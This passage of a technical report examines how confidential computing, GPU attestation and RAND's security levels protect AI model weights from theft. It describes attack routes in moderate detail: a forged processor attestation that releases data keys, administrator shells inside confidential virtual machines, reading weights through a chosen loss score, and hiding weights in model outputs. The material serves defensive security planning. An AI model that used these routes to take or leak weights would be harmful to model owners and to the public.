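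*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher overhead on an H200, a GPU of the older Hopper generation. The tests ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each, with inputs and answers of 128 tokens. The throughput overhead was 62.8 per cent for one request at a time and 35.0 per cent for 64. Judging by the paper's latency figures, these percentages are probably relative to the slower, confidential runs, which would mean that throughput fell by about 39 and 26 per cent.

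The difference between the two studies doesn't prove that Blackwell is better. Schambach and colleagues tested a small model with short texts, and fixed delays have the largest effect under those conditions. Asad and Grunseid also lost more than a third of the performance with a model of that size when they used unpatched software.

In EnclaveX, checking the attestations of the processor and the GPU took 1.2 seconds, which is negligible for a server that does it once at start-up. But the researchers had to skip part of the verification because their processor was a pre-production model and their software did not recognise all of the GPU's measurements.

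### What a forged attestation gives away

Chuang and colleagues used the key from their TEE.fail attack to forge the processor's attestation, which they combined with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. They tested this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in confidential virtual machines. A language-model service and a notebook service both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

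The attack worked without breaking into the GPU. A GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU answered the challenge, but the owner of the weights relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to that virtual machine. If an attacker can forge the evidence about the virtual machine, the owner can no longer trust that confirmation.

An attacker with a forged attestation can obtain the data key from any owner who doesn't restrict its release to listed machines. The attacker can then decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights, and cloud staff or an intruder on a storage server may already have a copy.

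An owner can replace a stolen signing key but not stolen weights, which keep working on any suitable computer. Encrypting the model again with a new data key protects only copies that the thief doesn't have. The thief can also remove the model's safety training.

The owner should therefore keep a list of approved processors, as Secret Network does. Every NVIDIA GPU has its own identity certificate, so the owner can list GPUs too. But a list doesn't stop a cloud provider from tampering with a listed server through an attack like DDRop. The confidential virtual machine holds the weights while loading them onto the GPU and controls the GPU afterwards, so someone who takes over the virtual machine can copy the weights back from the GPU.

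### When the approved program leaks

Even when attestation works correctly, the weights can be released to a flawed program. The program has to read the weights without ever sending them out, while accepting input from untrusted users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how it processes a request could let an attacker run code inside the protected environment. So could a mistake in the operating system, the machine-learning libraries or anything else in the software image.

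Removing unneeded components helps, but a program that serves a large model quickly is still large. The need for speed also makes careful review harder. Asad and Grunseid's best results depended on new patches to SGLang that were not yet in its standard version. The owner has to review each patch and then replace the old measurement in the key policy, as with AWS's measured images. The policy also has to reject images running in debug mode, which lets the host inspect them.

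The people who manage the servers may have a more direct way to get inside the confidential virtual machine. Many companies use Kubernetes to start and supervise programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine, with full rights. The hardware doesn't prevent this, because the command line runs inside the virtual machine. EnclaveX releases secrets only to a measured application, not to the whole virtual machine, and turns off the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory. These extra checks had no measurable effect on speed, but they depend on the virtual machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could still expose the application.

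The program should also erase the data key as soon as it has loaded the weights. An attacker who breaks in later must then either copy out the weights or force a restart and capture the key while the weights reload. At an inconspicuous 1 MB a second, copying 2 TB of weights takes 23 days.

### Training and models that span several servers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only inference, which means running a finished model. Training is harder to protect. An inference server loads fixed weights and runs a program that may stay the same for weeks. A training run changes the weights at every step and regularly saves them to storage, and each saved copy needs encryption. Researchers may also want to modify the training code at short notice, and each change needs a new approval.

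Training also sends much more data between GPUs. On eight B200s in one server, Asad and Grunseid measured 13 per cent more time per step for a model with 41 billion weights and 11 per cent more for one with about 43 billion that activates only some of them. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 13 per cent, but that range excludes a test of the first model with 8-bit arithmetic, which took 24 per cent longer.

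A large training run needs thousands of GPUs in many servers. Normally, network cards read and write GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU, with encryption at each stage. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead.

A rough estimate is possible for two servers that each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model. After every step, they exchange a 2-byte correction for each weight. Each of the eight GPUs in a server handles

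41 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 8 ≈ 10 GB.

At 10 GB a second, the GPU needs about one second to send its corrections to the processor and another to receive the other server's. These transfers add about 2 seconds to a 15.8-second step, not counting network time, although software can do some of the transferring during other work. At the slower rate of 3.5 GB a second, they would add almost 6 seconds.

Inference has the same problem when a model doesn't fit in one server. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the 2 TB model needs at least eleven GPUs, but the test server held eight. Storing each weight in 1 byte would shrink the model to 1 TB, so it would fit in one server, usually with a small loss of quality.

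TDISP, a standard that Microsoft's server HSM chip also supports, may eventually remove the need for staging buffers by letting a GPU or network card access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the PCIe link in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid's system, tested that June, still had to use staging buffers.

### Other accelerators in late 2026

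AI companies also run their models on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. The table's information on Amazon's and AMD's chips comes from a survey by elsiejang1 from early 2026, so newer products may offer more.

| Accelerator | Protection |
| --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper | Own attestation and protected memory, but no encryption between GPUs |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | The same, with encryption between GPUs |
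| Google TPU | Hardened platform for Google's own services; the TPU 8tx is marketed for confidential inference |
| AWS Trainium | Isolation by AWS's Nitro system, with no known equivalent of NVIDIA's protection on the chip |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted connection to a confidential virtual machine, with no protected environment of its own |

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative said that TPUs, the company's own AI chips, did not yet support confidential computing. In a technical brief on Private AI Compute, its service for processing personal data, Google claims that its TPU platform has security "comparable to a typical TEE", the general term for enclaves and confidential virtual machines. According to the brief, from the sixth generation of TPUs onward, only attested programs can run on these machines and administrators cannot access them. Both statements can be true if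 the representative meant a feature that cloud customers can use and check themselves.

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* now presents the TPU 8tx as a system "for secure and confidential inference". This is the manufacturer's own description, and a model owner would need to know what the chip attests, who signs the attestation and whether the memory and the links between chips are encrypted. Google also rents out NVIDIA's chips, and *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines with one type of Blackwell GPU were available as a preview that summer. According to Google Cloud (2026), Apple chose Google's cloud to expand its Private Cloud Compute, with Intel and NVIDIA as partners.

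On AMD's and Amazon's chips, an owner can use what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging, which extends the processor's protected environment to the accelerator. On AWS, the owner can combine this with attested release, but has to trust AWS's hypervisor to keep everyone else away from the accelerator and gets no separate attestation from the accelerator itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that bridging is "not airtight", partly because data may travel to the accelerator unencrypted. AMD's version encrypts that connection, but still depends on the security of the processor, which attacks like Fabricked have broken.

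Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. When a company puts the same weights on several kinds of chip, strict attestation on the NVIDIA servers doesn't protect the weights if a thief can copy them from another type of server.

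## What RAND's security levels for AI laboratories ask of this hardware

How well a company must guard its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes five classes of attacker and proposes a security level for each. The recommendations draw on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. RAND says they are not meant as a standard.

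RAND lists 38 attack routes, from guessed passwords to a military takeover of the data centre. Most have precedents in attacks on other kinds of system, and an attacker may need only one open route to succeed.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
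| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The figures for Level 3 describe the syndicate. An insider has far less money and expertise but already has access.

### Keys, processors and buildings

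Each level includes the requirements of those below it. The table shows what each one adds for the hardware and the building.

| Level | Keys and processors | Building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights encrypted with at least 128-bit keys; recent computers with a root of trust such as a TPM | Mainly a cloud provider's guarded data centre |
| 2 | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system; staff log in with hardware security keys | Authorised people only; visitors logged |
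| 3 | Separate machines for weights and their keys, not shared with other companies | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path; monthly searches for unauthorised devices |
| 4 | Confidential computing; special-purpose chips on every outside connection | At least a separate room, with no phones or laptops |
| 5 | Weights in an isolated network or in an HSM built for AI; no way to recover a lost key | Armed guards; nobody works alone; weekly device inspections |

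A service such as AWS KMS would probably satisfy Level 2. Level 4 is much stricter because RAND attaches three conditions to confidential computing. The protected environment must withstand physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the environment and stored nowhere else. The environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

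Attested release in its usual form does not meet the second condition, because a key service outside the protected environment also holds the data key. An owner could probably meet it by running the key service inside a protected environment too, an option Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe in their design paper.

For models in public use, Level 5 calls for a device that would hold the weights themselves, not just their key, in a tamper-resistant casing. Users could run or fine-tune the model, but the circuits would make it impossible to read the weights out. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left several design questions open, such as how chips would synchronise weights during training and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from many fine-tuning results.

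RAND therefore judged Level 5 unattainable at the time. It also described confidential computing on GPUs as immature and lacking protection against physical attacks. Standard cloud services probably couldn't provide the isolation that Level 4 requires.

Confidential GPUs have since become fast enough for many services, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA still don't promise the protection against physical attacks that RAND asks for. The 2024 report is a safer guide on this point than RAND's later *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which could mislead readers. The later guide lists Intel's, AMD's and Amazon's products as ready-made solutions and repeats a crypto custodian's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". WireTap and TEE.fail disproved that claim for some of the listed products.

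### Theft of stored files

If every stored copy of the weights is encrypted and the key is in an HSM, a thief who copies the files can't use them. RAND worries more about copies that nobody remembers, such as a checkpoint left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy. If one of these is unencrypted, a thief can use it without the key in the HSM.

At Level 2, the company searches its network for stray copies of the weights or prevents people from making them. At Level 3, it keeps the weights in a few central places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve making another full copy.

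### A malicious cloud administrator

RAND has no separate entry for this attacker, who combines two of its attack routes: direct physical access and access to information as a supplier. At levels 1 and 2, the company can use a cloud provider's data centre as it is, so it largely has to trust the people who run it. At level 3, outside services may not have access to the model weights.

Confidential computing, which RAND adds at Level 4, is meant to stop administrators from attacking through software. To prevent physical tampering, RAND also wants the company to control access to the room. No one should be able to reach the machines, alone or with one accomplice, without someone else's approval. A cloud customer can't easily enforce this when the provider employs the guards.

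The company also has to test the isolation by running software inside the protected area that keeps trying to contact the internet. One expert told RAND that on classified networks with no intended internet connection, unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year.

### An employee authorised to handle the weights

RAND asked experts how likely various attackers were to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The experts estimated that Level 3 and 4 attackers had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of successfully bribing or persuading an employee, and that Level 5 attackers had a chance above 80 per cent.

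Encryption doesn't stop theft by an employee whose job includes reading the decrypted weights. At Level 3, RAND recommends removing that access and giving researchers three other ways to work. They can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody can bring in or remove storage devices. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the limited server, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights.

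The reviewed functions have to be quite restrictive. If a researcher could choose the loss function (the formula that scores the model during training) and see the resulting score, they could define the score as the value of one weight, read it, and repeat this for every other weight. Popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally give full access to the weights, so they don't meet the requirement.

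At least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights. Level 4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

### An intruder in software that may read the weights

Attestation doesn't help here, because the intruder is inside the approved program. At Level 4, all outside connections pass through simple special-purpose chips that accept only requests to run the model or, where necessary, train it. The intruder can't open an ordinary file transfer through such a chip but could still hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers.

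The program itself should be small and rely on little outside code. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because it depends on so many other packages.

An attacker may also learn about the weights without breaking into anything. RAND cites researchers who extracted the embedding matrix, one layer of the model, from several OpenAI models by sending ordinary requests. No HSM or enclave can prevent this, because the hardware is supposed to release the answers. RAND recommends limiting requests per account, watching for unusual patterns and slightly altering the outputs, but considers these defences less reliable than most of the others it recommends.

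### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are so large that stealing them over a slow connection can take years. RAND warns that a thief may not need the full file, since a model often still works well when its weights are reduced to 4 bits each. It advises companies to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the actual size, which is 200 GB or less for the 2 TB model in the AWS example.

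One of RAND's examples allows each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need almost 17 years to take 200 GB. RAND also suggests a maximum of 50 accounts, and an intruder who controlled all of them would need only four months. Another example limits total output to 1 per cent of the weights a year, or 20 GB, so the same theft would take ten years.

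At Level 4 the limit covers every connection and is built into the hardware, for instance by using cables with little capacity. RAND suggests 5 per cent of the weights a year, which for this model means

100 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.2 KB a second.

At about 4 bytes per token, that is 800 tokens a second, enough for 16 users receiving 50 tokens a second each. Compressing the text would allow several times as many users, but still far fewer than a popular chatbot has.

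The company could run 1,000 protected copies, each with its own limit, and serve 16,000 users at once. But the copies would all run the same program, so an intruder who found a flaw in it might take over all of them and use them to send out 200 GB in under 18 hours. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on this calculation, the limits seem to suit a research server much better than a public service.

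A limit on outgoing data also does not protect a 32-byte data key, which can leave in a hundredth of a second at 3.2 KB a second. RAND similarly notes that side channels, which many experts consider too slow to leak a whole model, can leak the key that decrypts one. The rest of Level 4 therefore depends on the rule that the key never leaves the protected environment.

### How experts ranked the hardware in 2026

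In 2024 RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting model weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked in *AI Security Priorities* which work on AI security matters most and which gives the best return on effort.

Senior experts first suggested candidates in interviews. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the candidates at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The importance score is the average of the experts' ratings. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance with the effort required and the amount of work already under way.

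Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do. A tamper-proof module for weights, much like the device RAND wanted for Level 5, ranked eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Proposals scored lower on that measure if the experts found them difficult or if others were already working on them, so either could explain the result.

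The group was small, and its ranking is not fully independent of RAND's earlier work because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both documents. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which wrote the design paper with Anthropic and sells security services to AI companies. Gekker and colleagues disclose Irregular's interest and say independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

### What the AI developers have committed to

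Gekker and colleagues also summarise the positions of three leading developers.

| Developer | Published position | Project to use it for running models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Design paper on confidential inference | With Amazon, on AWS |
| OpenAI | Call to extend trusted computing to AI chips | With Microsoft, on Azure |
| Google DeepMind | Safety framework that specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models | None named |

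The published positions are plans or recommendations. Gekker and colleagues describe the two projects as under way, but they name no model whose weights already have this protection. They call the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial", and the possible obstacles they mention include managing keys at scale and investigating an incident inside a protected environment.

Google's Private AI Compute, described earlier, is closer to deployment. But Google presents it as protection for users' data, which doesn't show that every copy of the model weights it uses is equally well protected.

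### Cost, research and suppliers

The higher levels are expensive. For Level 3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, and for Level 4 about 100 people. It doesn't estimate the total cost. It argues that the money is worth spending because a thief who steals the weights can use the model without restrictions and avoids the cost of training, which it cites as $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND doesn't specify which models need which level. A company whose model poses little danger to the public may reasonably stop well below Level 4.

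Slower research may hurt a lab more than the expense of salaries. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects better interfaces to ease the conflict between security and productivity by letting researchers run experiments without reading the weights. That is plausible for routine fine-tuning but less so for researchers studying individual weights, who would have to work in the isolated room.

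Confidential computing also makes a company dependent on its chip supplier. At Level 4, RAND wants the source code for all hardware audited, and it names GPUs and network cards as particularly large gaps. At Level 5, it accepts only hardware that the company developed itself or that a highly trusted source, such as a national security agency, recommends. This reduces the risk of a bad supplier but leaves fewer suppliers to choose from.

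RAND also guards against a failed component by requiring two independent layers of security at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A GPU's memory firewall and its attestation key both come from NVIDIA, so they should hardly count as two independent layers. Gekker and colleagues recommend that manufacturers share common attestation formats, which would make it easier to combine or replace suppliers.

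### A state that can reach the machines

RAND's experts disagreed most about whether these measures can stop a powerful state. Some believed Level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND itself defines Level 5 only as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

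RAND relies on guards and inspections as well as the chip to resist a state's engineers. The guards and inspections are meant to keep the engineers from getting time alone with the chip. If they get it anyway, a tamper-resistant casing should delay them or destroy the secret. This reasoning is sound against spies who want to remain undetected, but weaker against soldiers who seize the building. Even then, an HSM that erases its contents when someone opens it could keep the weights from them.

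RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND says companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Such a government can order the company's staff to approve a copy, and hardware designed to release the weights when authorised users approve will then do so.
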